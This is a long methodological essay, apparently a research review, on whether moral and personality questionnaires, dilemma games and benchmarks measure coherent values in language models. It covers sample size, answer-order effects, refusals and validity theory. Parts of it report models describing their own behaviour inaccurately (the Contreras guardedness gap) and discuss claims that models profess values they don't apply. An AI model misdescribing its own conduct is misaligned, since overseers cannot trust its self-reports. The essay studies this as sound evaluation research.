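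Even a well-established negative correlation here wouldn't necessarily be a contradiction. Coppolillo and Ferrara write that egalitarianism and equality measure the same principle, but the most comparable correlation found in people is only 0.29. A respondent can reject the MFQ-2 item about everybody earning the same and still care about equal rights. They also see a conflict between the models' strong preference for merit and their high scores on universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and nature. But people with a stronger preference for merit tend to score slightly higher on care.

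At least one comparison with people uses mismatched scales. Coppolillo and Ferrara label one row of human correlations "self-direction", which in Schwartz's theory means independent thought and choosing one's own goals. But in the original study, those figures are for valuing cleanliness, devotion, spirituality and self-discipline, so a difference between people and models in this row can't show whether a relation has reversed.

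The data therefore don't support the negative conclusion about coherence, and they wouldn't support a positive one either. Correlations across models also describe only how models differ from each other, so even a much larger sample couldn't show how any one model represents loyalty or care.

### Four games

The games come from websites where members of the public make difficult choices. In the Moral Machine, the player decides what a self-driving car should do. In My Goodness, the player gives $100 to one of two recipients. In Last Haven, the player uses land for endangered species or for people, and in Tinker Tots, the player chooses an embryo. Coppolillo and Ferrara collected scenarios from ten sessions of each game and recorded how often the models favoured features such as youth or a larger number of lives.

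Some preferences changed from game to game. All three models favoured saving more lives in the Moral Machine, but Gemini had no clear preference for this in My Goodness, a game about giving to charity. Gemini also favoured men in the Moral Machine but neither sex in My Goodness. Qwen was neutral between the sexes in the Moral Machine, strongly favoured women in My Goodness and preferred male embryos. Preferences about age were more stable. In both the Moral Machine and My Goodness, Llama and Qwen favoured older people and Gemini favoured younger ones.

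Comparisons within one model don't depend on having many models, so the games are better evidence of inconsistency than the correlations are. But the options in each scenario differ in several ways at once. In one from My Goodness, the player can provide either food for ten girls in North America or medical care for 17 elderly women in Northern Africa. A model that picks the girls might prefer children, food aid or North America. Counting its choices would record a preference for helping fewer people, even if the number of recipients didn't influence the model.

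This could explain Gemini's apparent reversal. In My Goodness, Gemini usually chose itself when it was a possible recipient, and it most often gave to North America and chose money as the cause. If the other option would have helped more people, each of those choices lowered the share of choices that favoured more lives. Gemini might still favour larger numbers when everything else is equal. Estimating the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed, or at least leaving out the scenarios in which Gemini could pick itself, would help show whether it does.

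Some results may reflect a preference for one answer letter. The paper describes shuffling the questionnaire items but not swapping options A and B in the games. All three models tended to make the car swerve and to protect habitats, and both choices are option B in the examples the paper prints. There are too few examples to tell whether most scenarios had the same layout. If they did, a model that favoured B would tend to make both choices even if it had no moral view.

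Other results are strange enough to be worth checking. Llama and Qwen tended to save animals over people in the Moral Machine, which very few human players do, and Gemini tended to pick embryos with a higher risk of physical disease. Coppolillo and Ferrara suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected Gemini. Gemini may also have misread the embryo descriptions, which differ in phrases such as "moderately below average" and "slightly above average" chances of an illness. The error bars can't rule this out because they show variation over five repetitions of the same scenarios, and a model could misread a scenario the same way each time.

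### Seven questionnaires and nine models

Shao and colleagues tested more models, and newer ones, in April 2026. Besides the original MFQ and the OUS, their battery included scales for personality, social dominance, moral disengagement (the readiness to excuse one's own wrongdoing) and sadistic impulses. Most of the nine models scored high on fairness, care and impartial beneficence, and low on instrumental harm, social dominance, moral disengagement and sadism. Shao and colleagues attribute this similarity to shared goals in training and don't take it as evidence of a humanlike personality.

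These results aren't directly comparable with the MFQ-2 scores from MOSAIC, because the two versions of the questionnaire overlap only partly. When Atari and colleagues gave people both, scores on the two correlated at 0.76 for purity, 0.70 for loyalty and authority, and 0.57 for care. The old fairness score correlated at only 0.33 with the new equality score and 0.20 with the new proportionality score. So Gemini's low equality score in one study is compatible with the high fairness scores in the other.

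Repeated runs gave similar answers for every model, though Kimi-K2 was less consistent than the two GPT-5.4 models. Changing the language had a larger effect. In Chinese, scores were generally higher on purity, loyalty, authority and dominance and lower on fairness. When the researchers repeated the battery in June with a slightly different prompt, the MFQ's scores changed the most of the seven questionnaires. Updates to the models between April and June might explain some of that change.

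Shao and colleagues also had a better basis for correlating scales because they tested nine models. Prosocial and emotionally stable traits tended to contrast with dominance, moral disengagement and sadism, which broadly resembles the human pattern. The moral foundations scores lay between these groups, so the results don't clearly replicate the link found in people between care and low social dominance.

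But the analysis again treats each run as a separate respondent. Its 90 rows come from nine models, each run five times in two languages. The published network includes correlations as small as 0.30, whereas with nine independent models a correlation would need to be about 0.66 to be statistically significant. When the researchers compare Chinese and international developers elsewhere in the paper, they average each model's runs first and treat the nine models as the sample. They could do the same for the correlations. They call the network descriptive and don't claim it shows that the scales are valid for models in the way they are for people.

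One model, Kimi-K2, may also be responsible for much of the pattern. It had the highest scores on both parts of the social dominance scale, and the largest differences between pairs of models usually involved it. Recalculating the correlations without Kimi-K2 would show how much of the contrast remains.

Most of the correlations found in people would be hard to detect in any realistic set of models. A study needs about 17 independent models to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the one between care and empathic concern (0.63). It needs about 58 for care and social dominance (−0.36) and about 240 for equality and social dominance (−0.18).

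### The unanswered items

Shao and colleagues got no valid answer to 13.32% of the items (nearly 1,900 of 14,130). This share was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (1.94%) and highest for DeepSeek-V3.2 (37.81%). It was about 3% for the two Claude models, 11% for GPT-5.4, 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 20% to 21% for Kimi-K2 and Doubao-Seed-1.8.

The models were instructed to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. After an "N/A", the software sent the item again, up to five attempts in all, so a model that declined four times and then picked a number counts as having answered. The 13.32% therefore probably understates how often the models treated an item as inapplicable, although it also includes refusals and badly formatted answers.

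Models left more items unanswered in English (17.16%) than in Chinese (9.48%). The difference was largest for Kimi-K2, at 34.06% in English and 6.45% in Chinese. The content of the items doesn't easily explain this, since they cover the same things in both languages. In MOSAIC, models answered almost every item. Its MFQ-2 prompts called for only a number and included no option to decline, which may account for much of the difference between the two studies, though they also tested different models.

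Unanswered items affect any comparison between scales. They were common on the MFQ (15.33%) and the personality test (17.76%) but rare on the scales for social dominance, moral disengagement and sadism (all below 3.1%). Some items are easier to agree with than others, so two models with otherwise identical answers could get different loyalty scores if one skipped the item about pride in one's country's history. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on authority and purity, but it left 45% of all items in English unanswered. A correlation between either foundation and social dominance would partly depend on which moral items each model skipped.

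The models don't skip items at random, either. Shao and colleagues used only the unanswered items to identify which of the nine models had produced a run, and were right 67% to 78% of the time. Filling the gaps with average scores would therefore remove a real difference between the models, while dropping every item with a gap would leave few loyalty items to compare.

### The disagreement over social dominance

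Coppolillo and Ferrara report that all three of their models favoured social dominance, but most models in the later study scored low on it. Both studies used the same 16-item scale, so the choice of scale does not explain the disagreement.

The studies could conflict because they tested different models. They have no models in common, and models can differ on this scale, as Kimi-K2 did. But this would explain the conflict only if all three older models were unlike most of the newer ones. That remains possible, since nobody seems to have given the scale to both groups under the same conditions.

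The prompts also differed. Shao and colleagues told each model to answer as the current AI model, under its normal safety constraints and without playing a role. The MOSAIC prompts followed each questionnaire's own instructions, and the example prompt for the MFQ-2 contains no such guidance. Plisiecki and colleagues found that models sometimes answer differently when they take the respondent to be a person. Social dominance scores barely changed between the two prompts that Shao and colleagues used, but both contained the same instructions about answering as an AI, so the comparison can't show what happens without them.

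Scoring is another possibility. Half of the scale's items support hierarchy, such as the statement that some groups must be kept in their place, and half oppose it. Researchers have to reverse the scores on the opposing items before adding up the answers, so that strong support for equality counts as 1 instead of 7. Shao and colleagues state that they reversed items where the original scale required it, but Coppolillo and Ferrara don't say whether they did.

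A missed reversal could make a strongly egalitarian model look like a mild supporter of dominance. Each of the two subscales has four statements in favour of hierarchy and four against it, so its total can run from 8 to 56, with a midpoint of 32. A model that strongly opposes the first four and strongly supports the other four should score 8. Without the reversal, its four 1s and four 7s add up to 32. If it opposed hierarchy a little less firmly, with 2s instead of 1s, it would score 36, which is above the midpoint.

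The same mistake could produce the positive correlation with care. Without the reversal, the score mostly reflects how readily a model agrees with statements of either kind, and a model that agrees readily will also tend to score high on the MFQ-2. This is only a conjecture, because the researchers may have done the reversal without reporting it. Averaging the models' answers separately for the two kinds of statement would settle the question. If the models really favour dominance, they should agree with the statements that support hierarchy and reject those that oppose it.

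## How can a fault of the tests be told apart from a real difference in moral views?

A forgotten reversal in the scoring is easy to find once somebody suspects it, but faults caused by a model's reaction to the form of a test are harder to spot. Researchers can generally find them by changing something irrelevant to the moral question, such as the letter in front of an answer, and checking whether the model's answers change too. If a model really gives little weight to loyalty, its loyalty score should stay low whichever letters the researchers use.

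Some of these faults make two tests disagree even when the model's views stay the same. Others make tests agree for reasons unrelated to morality, so a researcher who guards only against false disagreement may find a high correlation that is weak evidence that the tests measure the same moral views.

### Labels and positions

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study by Takemoto that had given the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models, all from before 2025. They changed the labels for the two outcomes from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" and left the dilemmas unchanged. Llama 2 7B had chosen the two cases about equally often, but with the new labels it nearly always picked (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its estimated preferences reversed.

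A model that always picks (B) shouldn't appear to have any preferences, but it did here because Takemoto's program had distributed the outcomes unevenly between the two cases. The option that favoured the larger group was Case 1 about three times as often as Case 2, and the same was true of the options that favoured pets over humans and old people over young. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour larger groups, pets and the elderly. When Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas, two versions of the open model OLMo showed almost no preference on most features, and one of them answered "Case 2" 99% of the time.

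Oh and Demberg also swapped the labels and the contents separately, which makes it possible to tell a favourite label from a favourite position. Suppose the original prompt lists outcome X and then outcome Y:

| Order in the prompt | Model that prefers Y | Model that always picks the second option | Model that always picks "Case 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: X, Case 2: Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Case 2: X, Case 1: Y | Y | Y | X |
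| Case 1: Y, Case 2: X | Y | X | X |

Mistral 7B changed 10% of its choices when the labels were swapped and 78% when the contents were swapped. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label, but if the percentages count changes in the chosen outcome, a preference for one position explains them better.

Llama 3.1 70B was the most stable of the four models tested on all the variants. It changed 19% of its choices when the contents swapped places, but also about 11% when only the separators between parts of the prompt changed. Some of that 11% is probably random, since the models' answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Only 12.6% of its choices were the same under all 16 prompts, but that figure would have been about 2% if the changes had fallen on dilemmas at random, so its choices on some dilemmas must have been fairly stable. It was most consistent about saving more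 lives and saving humans over pets.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally in dilemmas. But a respondent who finds two outcomes equally bad might also choose based on the position of the options. The models were highly accurate on easy cases, where one option killed people and the other spared them, so they were able to follow the instructions.

Researchers can check for the effects of order and labels by presenting every item in both orders and with at least two sets of labels, then averaging the results. They should also repeat the original prompt unchanged to find out how many answers would have changed anyway.

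### Scales, refusals and constant answers

A model's rank can change if it tends to agree with most statements, or to avoid the ends of the scale, on only one of the two tests. Pairs of opposite statements help detect such habits. When Contreras gave his 25 models a standard personality questionnaire, the extraversion items about being outgoing had an internal consistency of .93. Including the items about being quiet or reserved lowered it to .17.

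The MFQ has no such pairs, so researchers would have to write the opposite statements themselves, and these should be direct denials of the originals. A parent can consistently want children to respect authority and to question it, so a model's agreement with both statements wouldn't prove that it agrees with everything.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals as wrong answers wherever a question had a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, so its score there doesn't show whether it was being cautious or didn't know the answers. On a moral test, the same rule would count a cautious refusal as rejection of a value. Researchers can rank the models three ways: with refusals counted as rejections, with refusals left out, and using only the items that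 every model answered. If the correlation between two tests depends on which ranking they use, they can't treat it as a finding about moral views.

It also helps to decide before the study when to exclude a model. Contreras planned to exclude any model that refused 40% of the items or gave identical answers in every run to 60% of them. None of his models came close to either limit.

Answers that never vary can make a correlation impossible to find, as happened with Claude 2.1 on the MFQ. The same can happen when models barely differ from each other, so Desai and colleagues dropped any benchmark on which the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible range. They also dropped the easy half of MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios, and kept the ambiguous half. To prevent this problem in his own items, Contreras avoided words like "always" and "never" and statements that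 no model would agree with, because both tend to produce uniform answers.

When a model gives the same number every time, researchers can sometimes use the probabilities it assigned to the other numbers. If a model always answers an item with 5 but leans slightly towards 4, only the probabilities would show it. These probabilities were available for seven of Contreras's models, and scores based on them correlated at .999 with averages over 30 runs.

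### Familiar items and mixed items

The MFQ has been public since 2008, and its items probably appear many times in models' training data, along with papers reporting how liberals and conservatives answer them. A model might therefore reproduce a typical set of answers to the questionnaire but judge an unfamiliar situation on other grounds. The two scores would then differ because one of the tests was in the training data.

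The best check for memorisation is to test a model on new items with the same content. If the model's rank on care is the same with the old items and the new ones, the rank doesn't depend on memory of the old ones. Marraffini and colleagues ran this check on the OUS with new utilitarianism statements, and the rankings mostly stayed the same. Researchers can also give a model the first half of a published item and see whether it completes the sentence word for word, though a model may recognise an item that it can't recite.

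Some items concern more than one value. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every foundation that each MFQ item concerned. The model always labelled the intended foundation, and for 4 of the 30 items it also labelled a second one. One of the four is the fairness item stating that fair treatment for everyone should be the main principle behind the government's laws. The model gave it a probability of 1.00 for fairness and 0.99 for authority. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the reference to the government and its laws with "society".

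The same method found 17 mixed items among the 40 in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Huang and colleagues compared with models' choices. Overlap is harder to avoid in this questionnaire because it has to separate ten values instead of five.

These labels describe an item's text, not how anyone answers it. Somebody who distrusts governments could agree strongly that laws should treat everyone fairly, and that answer would not indicate respect for authority. To check whether the overlap matters, researchers can correlate the models' answers to the item with their authority scores and with their scores on the other five fairness items. If the first correlation is as high as the second, they should leave the item out and recalculate the agreement between tests.

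### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Two tests can agree because they share a response format, as may have happened with the questionnaires in Jung and colleagues' study. Researchers can address this by including at least one test with a quite different format, such as a choice between two described actions.

Training may have made some models more inclined than others to give approved answers, and this could make tests agree whatever their format. One check is to add a scale for something admirable that has little to do with care, such as punctuality. If care scores on the questionnaire correlate as strongly with punctuality as with ratings of the care vignettes, both tests are probably measuring the tendency to give approved answers. Another check is to make models choose between two equally admirable answers. Contreras notes that this reduces the tendency in people but has had only partial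 success with models.

Giving both tests in one conversation can also make them agree, because the earlier answers stay in context. The number of questions can affect scores too. According to Contreras's literature review, Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that personality scores moved towards the desirable end as models answered more questions, by as much as 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was larger in more capable models. In a long conversation, this would affect the last test most.

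Running each test in a separate conversation prevents both effects. The researcher can also run the two tests together, in both orders, and estimate the carry-over from any extra agreement in the joint conversations.

### A worked matrix for care and authority

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix combines several of these checks. Suppose researchers measure care and authority in many models using three methods: a questionnaire (Q), ratings of vignettes (V), and choices between two actions (C). The numbers below are invented. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two measures of the same value are in bold.

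| | Q care | Q authority | V care | V authority | C care | C authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q care | (.85) | | | | | |
| Q authority | .20 | (.83) | | | | |
| V care | **.56** | .10 | (.86) | | | |
| V authority | .12 | **.54** | .22 | (.84) | | |
| C care | **.48** | .08 | **.50** | .11 | (.74) | |
| C authority | .09 | **.46** | .10 | **.47** | .18 | (.72) |

One of Campbell and Fiske's four requirements is that the correlations in bold be clearly above zero and large enough to take seriously. Here they range from .46 to .56, which would be good for moral tests.

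Each bold correlation should also be higher than the correlations between *different* values on the same two tests. The correlation of .56 between care on the questionnaire and care on the vignettes is well above the .10 and .12 beside it.

It's harder for a bold correlation to exceed the correlation between different values on the *same* test, because a shared format can raise only the same-test correlation. Care and authority scores correlate at .20 on the questionnaire and .22 on the vignettes, so .56 exceeds both, and the other five bold correlations also pass this comparison.

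Finally, the values should be related to each other in much the same way whichever tests the researchers use. Care and authority have a weak positive correlation in every case, from .08 to .22. Two values give only one correlation to compare, so a matrix of all five foundations would be a better check.

Now suppose that some models also choose high numbers more readily than others. This affects the questionnaire and the vignettes, which both use numbered scales, but not the choices. Suppose too that scores on the two rating tests are less closely related to the models' values than before.

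| | Q care | Q authority | V care | V authority | C care | C authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q care | (.85) | | | | | |
| Q authority | .42 | (.83) | | | | |
| V care | **.59** | .40 | (.86) | | | |
| V authority | .39 | **.57** | .43 | (.84) | | |
| C care | **.22** | .03 | **.24** | .02 | (.74) | |
| C authority | .01 | **.20** | .04 | **.21** | .12 | (.72) |

A researcher who gave only the questionnaire and the vignettes would find correlations of .59 and .57, slightly higher than before. Both exceed the correlations between different values on those tests, so the results would still look like convergent validity. The reliabilities haven't changed, because a habit can be as repeatable as a moral view.

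Care on the questionnaire correlates at only .22 with care in the choices, but at .42 with authority on the same questionnaire. All four bold correlations that involve choices fail this comparison. The correlation between care and authority also depends on the tests, since it is about .4 when both scores come from rating scales and almost zero when one comes from a choice.

### Self-report and behaviour in 25 models

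Contreras reports a multitrait-multimethod matrix for real models, but it correlates five habits that the models report about themselves with the five traits of the personality questionnaire. Both the habits and the traits are measured by self-description on the same five-point scale, and no habit is supposed to be the same thing as a trait. The table therefore has nothing corresponding to the bold correlations. The largest of its 25 correlations is .53, and none is significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

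Contreras's comparison of self-reports with behaviour is closer to what Campbell and Fiske had in mind. He gave each model 20 everyday requests five times, producing 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses for the five habits. Three language models rated the full set, but each skipped responses from its own developer's models. Contreras then correlated the averages for the 25 models.

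| Habit | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, gives structure) | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (stays within the request, withholds judgement) | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, offers of further help) | .40 | .20 | .53 |
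| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges mostly agreed about how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves bore little relation to either group's judgments. Guardedness is the clearest case, because it was the habit people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

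The items were new, so models can't have memorised them. The items also describe chatbot habits, so the gap can't come from asking a machine about human traits. But the 20 requests may have given models few chances to be guarded or deferential. None of the five habits is a moral value, so the study casts doubt on self-report in general more than it supports a conclusion about the MFQ.

The correlation of .53 between self-reports and model judges' ratings of responsiveness is relevant to moral studies that use language models as judges. Going by the model judges alone, the self-reports would have seemed fairly accurate, but their correlation with people's ratings of the same models was only .18. The agreement with the model judges remained after adjusting for the length and formatting of the responses. It could arise because the models and the judges share an idea of what a good assistant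 is like. The evidence is tentative, because the difference between .53 and .18 is barely significant (p = .04) in a single uncorrected test. Still, when one model judges another's moral advice, it would be sensible to have people rate a sample too.

### Fifty-six benchmarks, two of them moral

Desai and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of abilities and safety, grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure, and compared how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks because nearly all models did equally well or because scores depended on the format of the answer, which left 48.

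The final set of benchmarks includes none of the psychological tests of morality. Two of the benchmarks, MoralChoice and ETHICS, are about ethics. ETHICS tests knowledge of ethics and common values. Desai and colleagues also collected CIVICS, which concerns social values, but dropped it because the models' scores were too close together.

The two ethics benchmarks' rankings of models agreed less with each other than with rankings from tests of ability. Desai and colleagues also measured how much better they could predict individual answers by assuming that a pair of benchmarks measures two separate qualities instead of one. The gain was as small for an ethics benchmark paired with an ability benchmark as for two ability benchmarks. It was about five times as large for tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests paired with tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, which are meant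 to measure different faults.

This isn't necessarily a fault in ETHICS, because the benchmark has correct answers and more capable models should do better on it. MoralChoice is meant to reveal a model's beliefs, and knowing a lot about ethics is no obvious reason to hold any particular belief about a hard case. With only two benchmarks, agreement about ethics is also measured by a single correlation. A moral questionnaire that ranked models by general ability would be more worrying, since nobody claims that such questionnaires have correct answers. Researchers could detect this by adding one or two tests of ability to a moral study.

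Format clearly affected results on some other benchmarks. Rankings of models for racial bias and gender bias on the same benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske found the same pattern in the classmates' ratings from 1934.

Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified format only by whether a language model did the scoring, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and subject no longer helped predict the rankings. But a language model scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so the effects of format and subject are hard to separate here. The exception, a multiple-choice test of refusal,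 ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. This is better evidence that format affects rankings, but it comes from only one benchmark.

They also devised a test for whether a benchmark is mislabelled. It takes the benchmark's average correlation with benchmarks of a different kind and subtracts its average correlation with others of its own kind, ignoring signs. The accuracy score of BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with others of its own kind, by 0.15 on average (interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might miss that through prejudice or poor reasoning. With a few good measures each of loyalty and honesty, the same calculation could test Kirgis's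 suggestion that the loyalty vignettes partly measure honesty.

### A study that could tell the difference

In an adequate study, the researchers would write down before testing any models which scores they expect to correlate, roughly how strongly, and which they expect to be less closely related. For example, they should expect the care score on the MFQ to correlate more strongly with the care score on the vignettes than with the authority score on the MFQ. They might make no prediction about the correlation between the P-score and purity. They should also give every test, including any new set of choices, to a few hundred people, since otherwise nobody will know what a reasonable correlation looks like.

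The study would also need about 85 independent models to have a four-in-five chance of showing that a correlation of .56 in the first matrix above is really higher than one of .20. That many may not exist. Desai and colleagues' 53 models came from 31 families, and Contreras's 25 came from 17 developers. It makes sense to choose one or two models from as many developers as possible before adding more sizes of the same model, and to include models likely to differ in their values.

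Researchers should give each test, and preferably each item, in its own conversation. To study how earlier questions affect later answers, they can add a separate condition that combines the tests in one conversation.

Researchers should vary the wording and the order of the answers systematically. Two wordings of each item and two answer orders make four versions, and every model should answer all four equally often. This balances the averages and still lets researchers see how much each change affected the answers. At least one test should not use a numbered scale.

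Researchers should use the same versions to estimate reliability, by correlating scores from one wording with scores from the other. Repeated runs of one prompt give a worse estimate because they can't show how much a score depends on the wording. If the models' ranks on care change when only the wording does, there is little point in asking whether those ranks match those from another test.

They should compare the correlations only after that. They should give an interval for each correlation, and for the difference between the correlations for matching values and those for different ones. Desai and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole families of models, which allows for the similarity between models in the same family. Averaging over several values can also narrow the interval. In Contreras's study, the intervals for single habits were between 0.65 and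 0.88 wide, but the interval for the average of all five was 0.25 wide, from −0.07 to 0.18.

Suppose the matching scores correlate at .45 on average in people. If the average for models is .05, with an interval from −.10 to .20, and the scores are reliable and well spread out, then the tests agree less about models than about people. If the interval instead runs from −.10 to .60, the study was too small to tell.

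## What does disagreement between tests show about whether a model has coherent moral views?

Suppose a large study found that the MFQ and a set of everyday dilemmas rank models almost independently on loyalty, although the two tests agree fairly well about people. No study of moral tests has established such a result yet. It would not be enough to show that models lack coherent moral views, because at least four other explanations would fit the same correlation.

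### Five explanations for the same correlation

Take a model that strongly endorses loyalty on the MFQ and then advises a user to report a friend who cheated in an exam.

A model whose questionnaire score disagrees with its advice may have no stable moral outlook, and both results may depend on incidental wording. If so, each test should also give inconsistent results when its wording changes. Rewording the questionnaire items or swapping the answer options should change the score about as much as the score differs from the advice.

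The model may instead have several separate dispositions, such as one for rating statements and another for advising users. Each would be stable and carry over to new material of the same kind. A high MFQ loyalty score would predict a high score on a newly written loyalty questionnaire, and advice on one set of dilemmas would predict advice on another. But ratings and advice would not predict each other. The gap that Contreras found between self-report and behaviour fits this pattern, although he measured habits rather than moral values.

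A third possibility is that the construct found in people doesn't exist in models. A loyalty score makes sense for people because those who value loyalty to family also tend to value loyalty to country. A model's answers could be just as consistent but depend on something else, such as whether a developer would call something harmful. Loyalty items would then correlate with each other no more strongly than items from different foundations do, even within one questionnaire, and some other grouping would predict the answers better. Kirgis found a hint of this in the vignettes, where care scores correlated with purity and authority scores but not strongly with fairness scores.

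The model could also be responding sensibly to differences between situations. The exam case involves honesty and the interests of other students, which the MFQ's loyalty items don't mention. If that explains the model's advice, the advice should change if the friend cheats on a practice quiz instead of a medical licensing exam, but not if only the friend's name changes. Thoughtful people should also show a similar gap between their two scores.

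Finally, the model may profess values that it does not apply, which is the hypocrisy that Nunes and colleagues alleged. If so, it should score higher than people when it describes its principles and lower when it judges cases, especially for values that sound admirable. It should also recognise, when asked, that the exam case involves loyalty. If it doesn't, it has misunderstood the case rather than failed to apply its values.

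Different explanations may hold for different models, or for different values in one model. A tiny model that picks answers by their position has no moral outlook, so the other explanations don't apply to it. A large model might profess fairness insincerely but use good judgment about loyalty.

### Is validity a pattern of correlations or a matter of causes?

The conclusion we draw from a disagreement also depends on how we define a valid test. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, the pattern of relations that theory predicts. On this view, we define loyalty by saying what it is related to, and a loyalty test is valid to the extent that its scores show those relations.

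Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected this view in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On their account, a mercury thermometer measures temperature because heat expands the mercury, even if nobody has compared it with another thermometer. Correlations are only evidence about causes, and they can mislead. Shoe size doesn't measure schoolchildren's vocabulary, for example, even though the two correlate because both increase with age.

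The two views lead to different conclusions about the imagined study. If validity depends on a score's place in a network of relations, the MFQ loyalty score has lost one of the relations that gave it meaning. If enough others are also missing, either models have no such construct as loyalty or the word means something else when applied to them, and there is nothing more to find out. If validity depends on what causes the scores, we still have to ask what produced each one. A real loyalty-like attribute might produce the MFQ score while something else produces the advice, or the reverse. We would face the same question if the two scores agreed closely.

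The causal view is hard to apply to people because a psychologist can't increase a volunteer's loyalty and see which scores rise. Researchers can do something close to that with a language model. Even then, the factor that raises one model's score may not explain why that model scores higher than another.

### Testing coherence without a second questionnaire

A respondent's choices can contradict each other within a single task. If someone judges cruelty worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than cruelty, no ranking of the three fits her judgements. Economists and decision theorists call choices that avoid such cycles *transitive*. Researchers can test for transitivity without deciding which ranking is right.

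Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, borrowed a method that economists use to study shoppers. In October 2024, he asked 39 models, all now old, to answer five statements on a scale from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In the first round, a model could answer freely. In each of the other 160 rounds, it had to choose from a list of 100 complete sets of five answers. A shopper on a fixed budget can buy more apples only by buying fewer pears, and the model could similarly move one answer in a given direction only by making concessions on others. Because the lists came from overlapping ranges of answers, choices in different rounds could reveal contradictory preferences.

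Seror measured how far he had to relax the budgets before the contradictions disappeared, then did the same for 1,000 simulated respondents who chose at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95% of the random choosers, and two of the seven beat 99%.

If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed the 95% mark, but seven did. If the models were independent, random choice would produce seven or more passes in fewer than one in 300 such studies, so some of the seven probably had roughly stable preferences. The other 32 did not differ clearly from random choice. Several picked "Option 1" round after round, and one Mistral model added a note that its selection was random.

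Models could also pass with far less than full consistency. The lowest index among the seven was 0.33, where 1 means no contradictions. Seror points out that the index understates their consistency, because the option a model would have liked best was often missing from the list. He also estimated each passing model's ideal answers, which all lay between 2.2 and 3.1, and interpreted them as fairly neutral moral stances. This is weak evidence, because random choices from these lists would average about 2.5, which is in the same range. One of the seven, the very small Llama 3.2 1B, had answered 0 to every statement when it could choose freely.

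### Do models rank moral principles?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used the moral foundations vignettes to test five models from 2025 on seven principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, and care for people's bodies and for their feelings. Each of six blocks, ordered from the most serious acts to the mildest, contained one violation of each principle. For all 21 pairs in a block, each model chose the morally worse act, first with the acts in one order and then with them swapped. Five models, six blocks and two orders give 60 sets of 21 choices.

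The researchers didn't need repeated runs, because they read off the probabilities that a model gave to answering "1" or "2". This meant switching off any reasoning before the answer and leaving out Claude, whose developer doesn't release these probabilities. If $P_{xy}$ is the probability of judging $x$ worse than $y$, a set of choices can meet three standards:

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
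|---|---|---|
| Loose ranking | For some ranking, $P_{xy} \geq 0.5$ whenever $x$ ranks above $y$ | 36 of 60 |
| Firm ranking | The same, with $P_{xy} \geq 0.9$ | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | The model could be drawing a ranking at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

A mixture allows a model to change its mind, but it still has to satisfy conditions such as

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1$$

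Suppose a model always judges cruelty worse than cheating, and cheating worse than disloyalty. If a mixture of rankings described its judgments, every ranking in the mixture would have to put cruelty above disloyalty, so the model would always judge cruelty worse. If it instead judges cruelty worse only half the time, it still meets the standard for a loose ranking, but no mixture can describe it.

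The 36 loose rankings are far more than chance would produce. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 pairs are transitive, so a model that answered at random would give a transitive set less than once in 400 attempts. Only eight rankings were firm, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

Swapping the two acts should make no difference to somebody who is weighing how wrong they are. Yet in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed. This figure counts a swap of two neighbouring principles the same as a complete reversal. Where both orders produced a ranking, the published rankings allow a finer count:

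| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Pairs, out of 21, that changed places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17 and 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18 and 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

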